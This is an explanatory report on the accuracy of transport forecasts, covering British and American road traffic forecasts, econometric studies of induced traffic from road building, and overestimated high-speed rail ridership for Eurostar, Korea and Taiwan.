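Selection can produce the same shortfall even when forecasts are unbiased. Suppose a city considers three rail lines, each of which would carry 10,000 passengers a day, and forecasters predict 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000. If the city funds only the line with the highest forecast, ridership will fall 17 per cent short of that forecast, even though the three forecasts were right on average. The other two lines are never built, so their forecasts can't be checked, and it is hard to tell selection from optimism by looking only at completed projects.

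Selection should matter less for free roads, because American states receive much of their road money by formula and can build a road without an impressive forecast. Weaker selection could explain why traffic did not fall short of forecasts, but not why it exceeded them. Forecasters may have left out induced traffic, and they may also have missed decades of rising car ownership, suburban growth and women entering paid work. The reversal after 2003 suggests that this background growth explains a large part of the excess, because a model that omits induced traffic does so when traffic grows slowly as well as when it grows quickly.

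### British national forecasts since 1989

The effect of background growth is easier to see in Britain, because the transport ministry has forecast national traffic as well as traffic on individual roads. Goodwin compared the national forecasts with provisional figures for 2025. The first two forecasts cover Great Britain, and the later ones cover only England.

| Forecast made in | Growth from | Lowest forecast to 2025 | Central forecast | Highest forecast | Actual growth |
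|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1988 | 83% | 112% | 142% | 44% |
| 1997 | 1996 | 31% | 52% | 73% | 22% |
| 2008 | 2003 | 24% | 32% | 40% | 11% |
| 2011 | 2010 | 23% | 28% | 34% | 9% |
| 2013 | 2010 | 12% | 25% | 41% | 9% |
| 2015 | 2015 | 10% | 23% | 32% | 9% |

Each time, traffic grew less than even the lowest forecast. Covid reduced traffic, but Goodwin notes that all these forecasts already looked too high before the pandemic.

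He also thinks the later forecasts came closer, but they look better partly because they had fewer years in which to go wrong. He says the 2015 forecast almost matched the outcome, but only its lowest figure did. Its central figure implied growth of about 2 per cent a year, as the 1989 forecast had, while actual growth in both periods was about 1 per cent or a little less.

British forecasters had not always erred in this direction. The 1965 forecast for the next thirty years was almost exactly right, with 182 per cent growth expected and 183 per cent observed. The 1984 forecast was much too low, with 29 per cent growth expected by 1995 and 51 per cent observed.

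Part of the overestimate after 1989 came from the Treasury's economic forecasts. When officials reran the traffic forecasts with the economic growth that actually occurred, the results were closer to the traffic counts. But Goodwin does not think this explains the whole overestimate, and it may not be the main cause. Since the early 1990s, each new generation of young adults has driven less than the one before, and some of that difference has lasted as they have grown older.

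### Too high a forecast, and still more traffic

None of these errors measures induced demand. Suppose traffic on a road is 100 before it is widened. Forecasters predict 130 with the wider road, and the count a few years later is 120. Over the same years, traffic on comparable unimproved roads rises from 100 to 110. If traffic on the widened road would otherwise have grown by the same amount, the widening added 10.

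Suppose the forecasters had expected 125 without the widening.

| | Without the widening | With the widening | Added by the widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 125 | 130 | 5 |
| Outcome | 110 (estimated) | 120 | 10 |

The forecast of total traffic was too high, but the forecast of induced traffic was only half the actual amount. Someone looking only at the middle column would see traffic 8 per cent below forecast and might conclude that the road had attracted no extra drivers.

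The error can go the other way too. Suppose a fixed-demand model predicts 110, but the count is 120 and comparable roads also reach 120. Traffic has then exceeded the forecast without any induced traffic, because the forecasters underestimated background growth.

The calculation needs four numbers, and the forecast is not one of them:

traffic added = count after − count before × (comparison roads after ÷ comparison roads before).

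A tribunal that hears parking appeals could make the same mistake. If it expected AI agents to raise its caseload from 100 to 130 but the caseload reached only 120, it could not conclude that agents had brought few appeals unless it knew how many people would have appealed without them.

The formula works only if the comparison roads are similar to the widened road and lost little traffic to it. If they lost much, background growth will look too low. Regional traffic totals largely avoid this problem because one scheme hardly changes them, but they include many roads unlike the widened one. Agencies also tend to widen roads where they expect traffic to grow fastest, so traffic on the widened road might have grown faster than on the others even without the widening.

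### The wrong comparison for two decades

When SACTRA was preparing its 1994 report, British officials told the committee that if new roads induced traffic, the counts after opening would tend to exceed the forecasts. The counts did exceed the forecasts, but the officials then attributed this to the 1984 national forecasts, which had been too low, and suggested an adjustment. SACTRA questioned the adjustment, but the data were too poor to settle the matter, so it recommended a new monitoring programme.

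The programme that followed, Post-Opening Project Evaluation (POPE), covers major schemes opened since 2002 on England's motorways and trunk roads, which the government company National Highways now runs. About every two years, the agency published a summary that divided the schemes, without naming them, into those that "showed signs of induced traffic" and those that did not. A large and growing majority showed no signs. According to Goodwin, the analysts had compared the traffic counts with the original forecasts, which drew on national forecasts that were by then too high. This time nobody adjusted for that, so low counts were to be expected whether or not the roads had induced traffic.

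The error was easy to miss in a single report. In Highways England's *M1 Junction 25 to 28 Widening*, traffic five years after opening was 17 per cent below forecast. That shortfall could have occurred with a good deal of induced traffic or with none.

The countryside charity CPRE published critical analyses of the programme in 2006, with the government's Countryside Agency, and in 2017. The researchers compared traffic on improved roads with traffic on comparable unimproved roads in the same region, much as in the formula above. In a sample of named schemes, they found about as much induced traffic as SACTRA had found, or more. Goodwin writes that National Highways did not reply, but that after 2019 it stopped publishing summaries that found no signs of induced traffic in most schemes.

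National Highways adopted the critics' approach in its *POPE Methodology Manual* (2024). Evaluators now take the traffic before construction and scale it by the growth on roads of the same type in the same region to estimate what traffic would have been without the scheme. The manual describes the old method differently from Goodwin, as a comparison of traffic before and after the scheme with commentary on what else might have changed. Both accounts may be right if Goodwin means the summaries and the manual means the individual evaluations. On either account, the old method did not include an explicit counterfactual.

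National Highways kept that change in its *Major Enhancements evaluation approach* (2026), which tells evaluators to estimate a scheme's effect on traffic first and then compare that effect with the forecast. The agency's *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) factsheet* also separates two reasons for low traffic. If estimated traffic without the scheme is below the forecast without it, the forecasters overestimated background growth. If traffic with the scheme is below the forecast with it, the factsheet suggests that they were too optimistic about the project. That second inference can be wrong, as in the table above, where traffic with the widening is 10 below forecast entirely because background growth was 15 lower than expected.

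### The reports of February 2026

Evaluations of several motorway schemes went unpublished, some dating back to 2022 (Stonham, 2025, *‘Publish missing NH POPE Smart Motorway evaluations’ DfT urged*). National Highways released 16 of them on 5 February 2026 (The AA, 2026, *AA analysis of smart motorway reports 2026*). Most concerned "smart" motorways, which use electronic signs to vary the speed limit and often turn the hard shoulder into a traffic lane.

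Nearly all the reports still used the old method, but Goodwin found at least one that used the new method. National Highways' *M1 junctions 28 to 31 and junctions 32 to 35a* covers about 30 miles of motorway between Nottingham and Sheffield. Forecasters had predicted that traffic between junctions 28 and 32 would grow by 21 to 24 per cent from 2013 to 2022, but at most points it grew by 5 to 9 per cent. Over the same years, traffic grew by 6 per cent in both England and Yorkshire and the Humber, and by 10 per cent in the East Midlands.

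The new method shows little or no induced traffic on most of this road. The old comparison with the forecast would have led to the same conclusion, but for a bad reason. The result also depends on which area the road is compared with. At one location, traffic grew by 8 per cent, which was 2 percentage points more than in England as a whole but 2 points less than in the East Midlands. National Highways calls the measure "qualitative" because of such uncertainties.

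The two methods give different results between junctions 31 and 32, where traffic grew by 17 per cent. That is below the forecast of 21 per cent but 7 to 11 percentage points above the background trend. Yet the project added no lane to this short stretch. It had already been widened, and a separate small scheme gave it variable speed limits in 2014. The extra traffic may have been caused by the new lanes on either side, or by a local change that a regional average does not capture.

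If the motorway induced little traffic, one reason may be that it saved drivers little time. Southbound drivers between junctions 28 and 32 saved just over four minutes in the morning peak, compared with the estimated journey time without the scheme. At most other times the difference was less than a minute, and sometimes the journey was slower. Goodwin considers this evaluation proof that the method can work, but he would not treat it as a model for others, since Covid was still affecting traffic in 2022.

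National Highways had expected both parts of the scheme to give "high" or "very high" value for money, depending on how fast traffic grew. It now expects "low" value from one and "medium" from the other. Low traffic growth cannot be the only reason, because journeys between junctions 32 and 35a were slower than forecast in both directions at every time of day, even though traffic was 17 to 21 per cent below forecast. Fewer vehicles should have made journeys faster, so the forecasters must have misjudged speeds as well as demand.

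Other schemes had similar problems. *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance*, by the regulator ORR, notes that eight of the 11 five-year evaluations found schemes not on track to deliver the value expected of them. Transport Action Network, a campaign group that opposes road building, put the total benefit at under £2 billion, against a predicted £10 billion, in *‘Smart’ motorway reports expose costly failure*. These totals are also forecasts, because evaluators project 60 years of benefits from what they observe in the first few. They also don't show how much of the shortfall comes from induced traffic.

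Goodwin wants National Highways to recalculate induced traffic for all of the roughly 100 schemes evaluated since 2002, and to name the schemes. A single scheme is a poor guide because official guidance allows a 15 per cent gap between modelled and observed traffic, while induced traffic is often only about 10 per cent. But if 100 schemes each had an independent random error of 15 per cent, the error in their average would be about 1.5 per cent. Goodwin also objects to the agency's decision to replace its studies one and five years after opening with a single study after three years. SACTRA had concluded that induced traffic may double between the first year and the fifth, growth which a single study cannot detect.

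### Roads that stayed unbuilt

A road scheme's estimated benefit is the difference between two traffic forecasts, one with the road and one without it. Once the road opens, nobody can check the forecast without it. But agencies sometimes abandon or postpone a road after making both forecasts, and then the forecast without the road can be compared with traffic counts on the existing road.

Nicolaisen and Næss (2013), in *The (in)accuracy of travel demand forecasts*, checked forecasts for 15 Danish and 20 British projects this way. Some projects had been abandoned or postponed, and others were so delayed that construction had not begun by the forecast year. Nicolaisen and Næss also accepted traffic figures from the year before opening where building work would hardly have disturbed traffic. Actual traffic was on average 7 per cent below forecast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from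 3 to 11 per cent below. The errors were fairly consistent, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with about 40 in most studies of completed roads and railways.

Nicolaisen and Næss could not establish the cause, but they suspect that planners applied a fixed growth rate regardless of congestion, much as a fixed-demand model would.

Other causes are possible. National forecasts were too high for part of the period. Selection may have contributed here too, because an agency is more likely to postpone a road if traffic is growing more slowly than expected. Roads that went ahead on schedule might have had more accurate baselines, but we can't tell from this sample.

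The seven per cent error is smaller than the errors for railways, but it can matter more on a road close to capacity. Nicolaisen and Næss give the example of a motorway lane that can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour. Traffic moves 21 per cent slower than on an empty road when the lane carries 1,900 vehicles an hour, and 43 per cent slower when it carries 1,995, only 5 per cent more.

Suppose cars travel at 100 km/h when the road is empty, so 10 km takes 6 minutes. With 1,900 vehicles an hour the journey takes 7.6 minutes, and with 1,995 it takes 10.5. A planner who expects 1,995 when the actual number is 1,900 will estimate that a new road that removes the delay saves each driver 4.5 minutes, but the true saving is 1.6. A 5 per cent error in the baseline therefore nearly triples the estimated benefit per driver, even if the forecast for the new road is perfect.

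The earlier studies of free roads found the opposite error in forecasts of traffic with the road built, which were too low. Both errors make the time saving look larger than it is, so they would have added up rather than cancelled out if they had affected the same scheme.

### What planners have tried

The simplest remedy is to keep the forecasts. America's Federal Transit Administration requires cities that receive its money for major public transport projects to archive their forecasts at two stages of planning and again when it decides on funding. About two years after a project opens, the city reports what happened and explains why it differed from the forecasts. NCHRP notes that public transport forecasts have become more accurate, and that the administration credits closer scrutiny and better tools. The improvement has been slow and uneven, and nobody has compared it with what would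 have happened without the rule.

France has gone further for its largest projects, with permanent observatories that start collecting data when the government approves a scheme. The International Transport Forum's *Ex-Post Assessment of Transport Investments and Policy Interventions* (2017) reports that the observatories have led to much better data. It also reports that many countries require evaluation after opening but few enforce the rule, often because nobody has set money aside. Evaluators can seldom reconstruct missing data later. On the M1, National Highways could not check the forecast time savings between junctions 28 and 32 in 2022 because it had no forecast of journey times beyond 2015.

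Archives also let forecasters test a complicated method against a simple one. The only systematic programme of such tests that NCHRP knows of is in hurricane forecasting. The American weather service runs new methods alongside the official ones on the same data, and adopts those that are more accurate. Its forecasts of storms' tracks and intensity improved by 10 per cent in five years.

Another remedy is to publish a range based on past errors. Using the results for the 1,291 projects, a planner who expects 20,000 vehicles a day would give a range of about 12,500 to 27,400. Nine in ten of those projects fell within the equivalent limits, but the share may differ for future projects. This range is for total traffic, and it is far too wide to show whether a road will induce 2,000 extra vehicles a day or none. A range for induced traffic would have to be based on past errors in forecasting it,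 which agencies have rarely measured.

Reference class forecasting uses the same kind of record to correct new forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky proposed it to counter the inside view, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later recommended it for transport. A forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out how far their forecasts missed, and adjusts the new one accordingly. If a rail line's promoters predict 10,000 passengers a day and past lines fell 16 to 44 per cent short on average, the corrected figure is between 5,600 and 8,400. In 2016 Schmitt identified three such groups from 65 American public transport projects. Planners can use these groups to correct forecasts for new lines, but testing the method means waiting for those lines to open.

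The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. That has been a fairly safe assumption for railways, at least about the direction of the errors, but not for roads. The British forecast of 1984 was too low, and a forecaster who corrected for that in 1989 would have raised a new forecast that was already far too high. The errors in American road forecasts also changed direction, around 2003.

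British officials have relied more on scenarios, in which they rerun their models with different assumptions. This method produced the older ranges, which were too narrow. The lowest figure in the 1989 forecast was 83 per cent growth, but traffic grew by 44 per cent. The M1's value for money also fell outside its forecast range. The Department for Transport's *National road traffic projections 2022* uses seven standard scenarios, which vary factors such as population, economic growth and people's behaviour. One of them, "behavioural change", assumes that the economy grows as expected but the trend for younger people to drive less continues. In the department's illustration, a road has one of its two lowest benefit-cost ratios under this scenario.

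It is too early to judge the 2022 projections against traffic counts. As far as Goodwin knows, nobody seeking approval for a road has yet used the behavioural-change scenario in their submission.

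## Natural experiments on how much traffic new roads create

Comparing a widened road with unimproved ones can mislead, because highway agencies choose which roads to widen. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing whole cities, and by looking for differences in road building unrelated to how much people wanted to drive.

These studies estimate the elasticity of vehicle-kilometres to road capacity, usually written ρ. They measure capacity in lane-kilometres, so one kilometre of four-lane road counts as four. Suppose a city has 1,000 lane-kilometres carrying 10 million vehicle-kilometres a day, and it adds 100 lane-kilometres. If ρ is 0, traffic stays at 10 million and the average lane carries 9 per cent less. If ρ is 0.5, traffic rises to about 10.5 million and the average lane carries 5 per cent less. If ρ is 1, traffic rises to 11 million and the lanes are as full as before,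 and if ρ is above 1, they are fuller.

The American economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1962 that peak-hour traffic on urban expressways rises to meet maximum capacity. Economists now call the claim that ρ is 1 the "fundamental law of road congestion."

### Roads follow traffic as well as creating it

Cities with more road have more traffic, but this doesn't show that the roads caused it. *Induced Demand: An Urban and Metropolitan Perspective* (Cervero, 2001) cites a study of 60 years of Chicago data, in which the major population gains near two tollways came more than a decade before construction. A sceptic could therefore attribute most of the correlation to planners building roads where demand was already growing. The correlation could also understate the effect of roads, if governments build them to prop up declining cities. Comparisons of firms with and without AI agents would have the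 same problem, since a firm may buy agents because its workload is already growing.

Results have varied widely in studies that compare improved roads with similar unimproved ones. In 20 British comparisons that Cervero describes, induced traffic accounted for 7 to 66 per cent of traffic growth. In Melbourne, traffic grew by 1.7 per cent a year in a corridor where a new link joined a freeway to a main road, but by 2.7 per cent on two control routes. Mokhtarian and colleagues studied 18 stretches of Californian highway and found practically the same traffic growth on improved and unimproved roads, but warned that they could not choose truly random and similar controls.

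### Old plans and expedition routes

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, used data on interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They first compared cities with one another, holding population and geography constant. They then used panel data to compare changes in traffic with changes in road capacity in the same cities over time. The second comparison removes the effects of a city's permanent features, such as its climate or hills, but not the effects of a local boom that brings both more traffic and more road building in the same decade.

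To isolate the effect of roads on driving, Duranton and Turner used three instruments. An instrument is something that affects how much road a city has but has no other connection with how much people drive there. Theirs were a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the main railway lines of 1898, and the routes of major expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Road builders often reused railway routes, and explorers had looked for easy ways through the country that later suited roads.

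Suppose the 1947 plan gave one group of cities more highway than another group of the same size. If the first group now has 20 per cent more interstate and 20 per cent more interstate traffic, ρ is about 1. The estimate uses only the differences in road capacity that the old plan predicts, so it leaves out roads that agencies built in response to recent traffic.

The method fails if the old routes affect today's traffic other than through their effect on today's roads. The planners of 1947 wanted to connect the main cities and serve national defence. They gave larger cities more highway, and larger cities have more traffic anyway, so Duranton and Turner had to hold population constant. But the plan did not favour cities that were growing quickly at the time. The railways may fail for a different reason, since a rail hub in 1898 may have become a warehousing centre, with many lorries whether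 or not it got an interstate. Adding controls for income, education and manufacturing hardly changed the estimate, which is somewhat reassuring.

| Comparison | ρ for interstate highways |
|---|---|
| Between cities, no controls | 1.23 to 1.25 |
| Between cities, holding population and geography constant | 0.86 |
| Changes within cities | 1.00 |
| All three instruments | 1.03 |
| 1947 plan alone | 1.10 |
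| 1898 railways alone | 1.03 |
| Expedition routes alone | 0.75 |

Duranton and Turner's preferred estimate of the elasticity is 1.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.25, so the data are consistent with both a value of exactly 1 and one somewhat below it. Using instruments raised the estimate from 0.86, although the usual worry is that the simple comparison is too high because planners build where traffic is growing. Duranton and Turner infer that interstates had tended to go to cities with weaker demand for travel.

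They also checked whether lanes added between 1993 and 2003 were linked to traffic growth in the decade before, which would suggest that roads were built where traffic was already growing. They found a small positive link, but the main result did not change when they allowed for it.

### Where the extra traffic comes from

Duranton and Turner's preferred estimate is that adding 10 per cent to a city's interstates raises traffic on them by 10.3 per cent. They also looked for the sources of that increase.

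| Source | Share of the extra interstate traffic |
|---|---|
| Lorries and other commercial traffic | 19 to 29% |
| More driving by households | 9 to 39% |
| People moving to the city | 5 to 21% |
| Traffic diverted from other roads | 0 to 10% |

The range for households is wide because the travel surveys record how far people drive but not on which roads. Household driving rises by about 1.1 per cent. This explains 9 per cent of the new interstate traffic if people spread the extra driving evenly over all roads, and 39 per cent if they do all of it on interstates. Together, the four sources explain from a third of the new interstate traffic, with each at the bottom of its range, to almost all of it, with each at the top. The low figure for diversion matters most because it suggests that the new interstate traffic was not just diverted from other roads.

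Even with an elasticity of 1, new roads caused only a small part of the growth in American traffic. Between 1983 and 2003, interstate lane-kilometres in the average metropolitan area rose by 12 per cent, which would have raised traffic by about the same percentage. Traffic actually rose by 105 per cent.

### Results from other countries

European cities are more compact than American ones and have better public transport. *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter* (Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal, 2021) covers 545 European cities from 1985 to 2005, with Roman roads as the main instrument. Its preferred estimate of ρ is 1.2, which is not statistically different from 1. It also cites an estimate of 1.24 for expressways in Japan.

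In European cities without tolls ρ was 1.9, and in cities with tolls on every highway it was 0.3. Most tolls in the period were meant to pay for construction and maintenance, not to reduce congestion. But governments may still have put them on particular kinds of road, so the paper advises treating the result with caution.

Ossokina and colleagues found that traffic rose strongly after intercity highways in the Netherlands were widened, but by less than capacity did. The time drivers saved was worth about 40 per cent of what the projects cost.

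### Can the answer be 1?

*“Downs's Law” under the lens of theory* (Anas, 2024) argues that wider roads must relieve congestion. If ρ is 1, every lane is as full and driving is as slow as before. Drivers then have no reason to drive more, so the extra traffic is hard to explain.

A little algebra makes the argument exact. Let *a* be the percentage rise in travel time when traffic per lane rises by one per cent, and let *e* be the percentage fall in driving when travel time rises by one per cent. Add one per cent to capacity. Traffic rises by ρ per cent, so traffic per lane falls by 1 − ρ per cent and travel time falls by *a*(1 − ρ) per cent. Driving therefore rises by *ea*(1 − ρ) per cent, which must itself equal ρ. Solving gives

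ρ = *ae* ÷ (1 + *ae*),

which is below 1 for any finite *a* and *e*. On the road worked through at the start, before its widening, *a* was two-thirds and *e* was 1, which makes ρ 0.4. Take a road at full capacity where delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, so that *a* is about 2.7, and use Noland and Lem's long-run American elasticity of driving to travel time, −1.18. Then ρ is 0.76. That is just below the bottom of Duranton and Turner's confidence interval, and few roads are that busy all day.

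The law does not hold in Anas's models, even when people can move to the city. He allows rents, incomes and the number of residents to change, and proves in each case that more road capacity lowers congestion in both the short and long run. If easier travel attracts people to a city, they stop coming before travel times rise above their old level, because by then travel is no longer easier than it was.

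Anas also objects to how Duranton and Turner measured congestion. They had no long record of speeds, so they used traffic per lane, but transport economists usually use the word congestion to mean delay. If the extra driving happens in the evening, for example, the morning queue can get shorter even though yearly traffic per lane stays the same.

Direct evidence on speed is mixed. The Dutch widenings saved time, as Anas would expect. But Kim found that repairs to urban freeways in California sped up traffic for only about a year. Akbar and colleagues compared cities in India and around the world and found no effect of the stock of major roads on speeds in congested traffic.

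*Highway traffic in Britain* (Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner, 2024) was meant to support Anas but has made the puzzle harder. It covers 218 travel-to-work areas, districts in which most people both live and work, from 2001 to 2020. Using an instrument based on the railways of 1870, it estimates ρ at 1.84, with a confidence interval from about 1.6 to 2.1. Without the instrument, its estimates run from 1.55 to 1.78.

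They also find that 1 per cent more road capacity raises population by 0.72 per cent and employment by 0.70 per cent. Because both figures are below 1, they conclude that driving does not become more costly. Their own traffic estimate does not support this conclusion. With a ρ of 1.84, 10 per cent more road brings 19 per cent more traffic, so the average lane carries 8 per cent more traffic. Population growth can slow drivers only by adding traffic, which the estimate already includes.

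The 1.84 may be too high. It comes largely from comparing different areas in the same year without holding population constant, so it partly reflects bigger places having more roads and more drivers. But an estimate from changes within each area, with population held constant, is still 1.64. The road data are also questionable, because they show highway capacity in Glasgow growing by 281 per cent in a period when the total length of Britain's highways grew by about 2 per cent. It is hard to believe that all of Glasgow's recorded growth came from new construction.

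### A second car

*Who Drives the Fundamental Law of Road Congestion?* (Amedi, 2026), a Bank of Israel paper, offers a possible solution. Anas assumes that all drivers already have cars, so a wider road can only change how much they drive. If some people don't have a car, a wider road can also lead them to buy one, and traffic can then grow because more people drive, even if no existing driver goes any farther.

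In Amedi's basic model, everyone in a region has the same income *I* and the same tastes. Owning a car costs a fixed amount *O*. A person who drives *X* kilometres gets a benefit of *W·h(X)*, where the constant *W* reflects how much people value travel, and *h* rises with distance but more and more slowly. Money not spent on the car buys other goods, whose value is *m(I)* for people without a car and *m(I − O)* for owners. The time and trouble of driving one kilometre is *T* = *f*(total traffic ÷ *R*), where *R* is road capacity and *f* rises as the road gets more crowded.

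An owner keeps driving until one more kilometre is worth exactly what it costs, so *T* = *W·h′(X)*, where *h′* is the slope of *h*. While some people own cars and others do not, both choices must be equally good, or everyone would switch to the better one. That requires

*W* × [*h(X)* − *X·h′(X)*] = *m(I)* − *m(I − O)*.

The left side is what an owner gains from driving, and the right side is the value of the goods they give up to pay for the car. Road capacity is not in the equation, so a new road does not change the distance each owner drives. It also leaves *T* unchanged in the end. The new lanes make driving easier at first, but then people without cars start buying cars until the roads are as crowded as before.

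Suppose 500 of 1,000 adults own cars and each drives 12,000 km a year. After a 10 per cent increase in road capacity, 550 own cars and each still drives 12,000 km. Traffic has also grown by 10 per cent, so ρ is 1.

Once everyone owns a car, this cannot continue. Amedi then sets the population to 1, so that *X* is both one person's driving and the total, and the balance between cost and benefit becomes *f(X/R)* = *W·h′(X)*. Differentiating both sides with respect to *R* and multiplying the change in *X* by *R/X* gives

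ρ = *f′* ÷ (*f′* − *W·R·h″*).

Here *f′* is the rate at which the cost of a kilometre rises with traffic per unit of road, and *h″* is the rate at which the slope of *h* changes as people drive more. Each extra kilometre is worth less than the last, so *h″* is negative, which makes the denominator larger than the numerator and puts ρ between 0 and 1. If *f′* is 3 and *W·R·h″* is −1, ρ is 0.75. On an emptier road where *f′* is 1, ρ would be 0.5.

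The model answers part of Anas's objection. Estimates of how drivers respond to travel time miss the people who become drivers, so they can be low even when the response of a whole city is high. But ρ is exactly 1 only because the model treats everyone as identical, so that at one particular cost of driving any number of them will buy a car. When incomes differ, ρ cannot be above 1 on the model's assumptions, although Amedi writes that it can. A value above 1 would mean more traffic per lane and so a higher cost of driving, which would not lead anyone to buy a car or drive farther. Anas's inequality therefore holds again, though ρ may be close to 1.

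Amedi tested the idea with records covering 3.2 million Israeli adults, about two-thirds of the adult population. Annual inspections record the mileage of Israeli cars, so Amedi could see how many cars the residents of each neighbourhood owned and how far they drove them in 2015 and 2019. Amedi measured road capacity as the lane-kilometres within 10 km.

In urban neighbourhoods ρ was 0.75, of which 0.57 came from the number of cars and 0.18 from the distance driven per car. Households that kept the same home and the same number of cars did not measurably change how far they drove. Outside urban areas ρ was 0.12, which is not statistically different from zero. In the cores of the largest cities, including Tel Aviv and Jerusalem, the estimate was above 1. The model cannot produce a value that high, so if the estimate is right, something outside the model must be contributing, perhaps bus service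 that gets worse as passengers leave, as in the Downs–Thomson paradox.

The strongest response came from households that already had one car. Couples without children or with children under six, people aged 30 to 35 and those on low to middle incomes also responded more than others. Amedi's estimates imply that 10 per cent more road leads to about 5.6 extra cars for every 100 urban households, but only about 1.9 extra households with a car. Roughly two-thirds of the additional cars are therefore second or later cars. This fits the idea of an extensive margin, but not the model's assumption that people own one car or none.

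Amedi used no instrument and relied instead on controls for population, income, public transport and earlier growth in car ownership. Planners may have known things about a neighbourhood that these controls miss, but Amedi calculates that such factors would have to matter almost six times as much as the controls to reduce the urban effect to zero. The choice of radius matters more. The urban ρ is 0.44 when counting roads within 5 km and 0.94 when counting those within 15 km, so it is unclear how close Israeli cities come to the law. The figures also cover only residents' cars, which leaves out most of the commercial traffic that was so important in America.

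### How the response builds

Cervero reports the most complete account of how traffic on individual roads changed over time. In that work, Hansen and colleagues studied 18 stretches of Californian highway that the state widened between 1970 and 1990, and estimated what traffic would have been without the extra lanes.

| Time since widening | ρ on the widened stretch |
|---|---|
| First four years | 0.2 to 0.3 |
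| After 10 years | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| After 16 years | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Estimates for whole regions are higher, and the effect reaches its full size sooner. ACCESS's *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments* describes Hansen's work on 14 Californian metropolitan areas, which found that 10 per cent more capacity led to 9 per cent more traffic within three or four years. Regional estimates are higher partly because they include the extra driving on streets that feed a highway, which counts on the highway miss. But these studies did less than Duranton and Turner to separate cause from effect, and traffic would also grow quickly if agencies had timed the new lanes to meet rising demand.

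In Duranton and Turner's data, lanes added in one decade had no detectable effect on traffic growth in the next, which suggests that most of the traffic response happens within ten years. Migration takes longer. In earlier work, they found that 10 per cent more road raised a city's population by 1.3 per cent after ten years and 2 per cent after twenty.

The British study found the same ρ whether it used yearly data or only the first and last years. This tells us little about how quickly new roads create traffic, because the study mostly compares places that have long had different amounts of road.

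### Calculators

A planner can use these results without running a traffic model. Volker and Handy (2022), in *Updating the Induced Travel Calculator*, describe an online tool from the University of California, Davis. The calculation behind a tool of this kind is

induced vehicle-kilometres = existing vehicle-kilometres × percentage increase in lane-kilometres × ρ.

If a region's highways have 2,000 lane-kilometres and carry 20 million vehicle-kilometres a day, a project that adds 20 lane-kilometres increases capacity by 1 per cent. With a ρ of 1, it will eventually induce 1 per cent more traffic, or 200,000 vehicle-kilometres a day. This method cannot leave out induced traffic by accident, as a four-step model does when nobody reruns its early steps. In 2020 an expert panel advised California's state agencies on both methods in Deakin, Dock and colleagues' *Calculating and Forecasting Induced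 Vehicle Miles of Travel Resulting from Highway Projects*. The panel included both Handy and McNally, the defender of conventional models.

A calculator's weakness is that it applies an average to a particular road. Cervero points out that half a mile of extra lane on a crowded bridge helps drivers far more than half a mile in uncongested outer suburbs, yet both count as the same increase in capacity. Drivers respond to the time they save, and lane-kilometres are only a proxy for it. In the example above, using Amedi's ρ of 0.12 for places outside Israeli cities would cut the induced traffic from 200,000 to 24,000 vehicle-kilometres a day.

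The average may also be out of date. Duranton and Turner's estimates of ρ fell from slightly above 1 in 1983 to slightly below 1 in 2003, although the decline was not statistically significant. Amedi suggests that rising car ownership explains the decline. America had 658 vehicles per 1,000 people in 1983, 795 in 2003 and 913 in 2023, so fewer people are left to buy a first or second car. Amedi therefore expects ρ to be below 1 in most American cities today.

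A calculator with a different ρ for each city would be better, but nobody knows how to set those values. Chang, Indra and Maiti reanalysed Duranton and Turner's data and again found an average of about 1, but with large differences between cities. They argue that ρ should be lower where roads were already more congested. Amedi's model and Israeli data suggest the opposite.

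## High-speed rail: ridership forecasts and where the passengers came from

High-speed railways offer better evidence than roads of what travellers would have done without the new route. Traffic counts seldom show this for drivers. Rail planners predicted how many passengers would switch from aeroplanes, ferries and older trains, and researchers could later interview those passengers and check what had happened to the rival services. The rail forecasts were often much less accurate than those for roads.

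Eurostar is the best-documented case. Its trains have run through the Channel Tunnel from London to Paris and Brussels since late 1994. In Britain they now use High Speed 1, a 109 km line that opened in two sections, in 2003 and 2007. HS2 Limited's *Review of HS1 demand forecasts* (2012) collects two decades of predictions. The consultancy Booz & Company wrote the review and had itself made the last three of the Eurostar forecasts below.

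| Service and date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostar, 1995 | About 28 million a year by 2010 | 9.5 million | −66% |
| Eurostar, 1997/98 | 13.8 million in 2010 | 9.5 million | −31% |
| Eurostar, 2000 | 11.0 million in 2010 | 9.5 million | −13% |
| Eurostar, 2004/05 | 9.3 million in 2010 | 9.5 million | +2% |
| Korea, 1991 | 200,000 a day in the first year | About 70,000 | −65% |
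| Taiwan, 1990s | 180,000 to 360,000 a day | About 80,000 in 2009 | −56% to −78% |

The 1995 figure came from companies bidding to build High Speed 1, and the winner was supposed to borrow against Eurostar's revenue. When fewer passengers came than forecast, the government guaranteed the debt. The National Audit Office's *The completion and sale of High Speed 1* (2012) estimates that the line could cost taxpayers £10.2 billion by 2070. It attributes the forecasting error partly to the project being new, so that forecasters had no comparable data.

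Korea's high-speed service, KTX, opened in April 2004 and took 142 days to carry its first 10 million passengers, or about 70,000 a day. That count covers two lines, while the 1991 study's forecast covered only the Seoul–Busan line, so the shortfall was larger than the count suggests. The same study forecast 330,000 passengers a day twelve years later, according to the High Speed Rail Alliance's *High Speed Rail in South Korea*. In 2025 the entire KTX network still carried only 246,000 a day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *21 Years Since KTX Opening* (2025).

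In Taiwan, the operating company adopted the lowest of five forecasts and still expected more than twice the passengers it had in 2009. Its former chairwoman said the estimates had been too optimistic in order to attract investors, while the transport minister answered that conditions had changed since the 1990s (*MOTC defends estimates for high-speed rail*, Taipei Times, 2009). Lin's *High Speed Rail Ridership Forecast Study* (2014) says the forecasters may have relied on experience from other countries that did not suit Taiwan. Lin's own model, built from Taiwanese data, came within 15 per cent of actual ridership.

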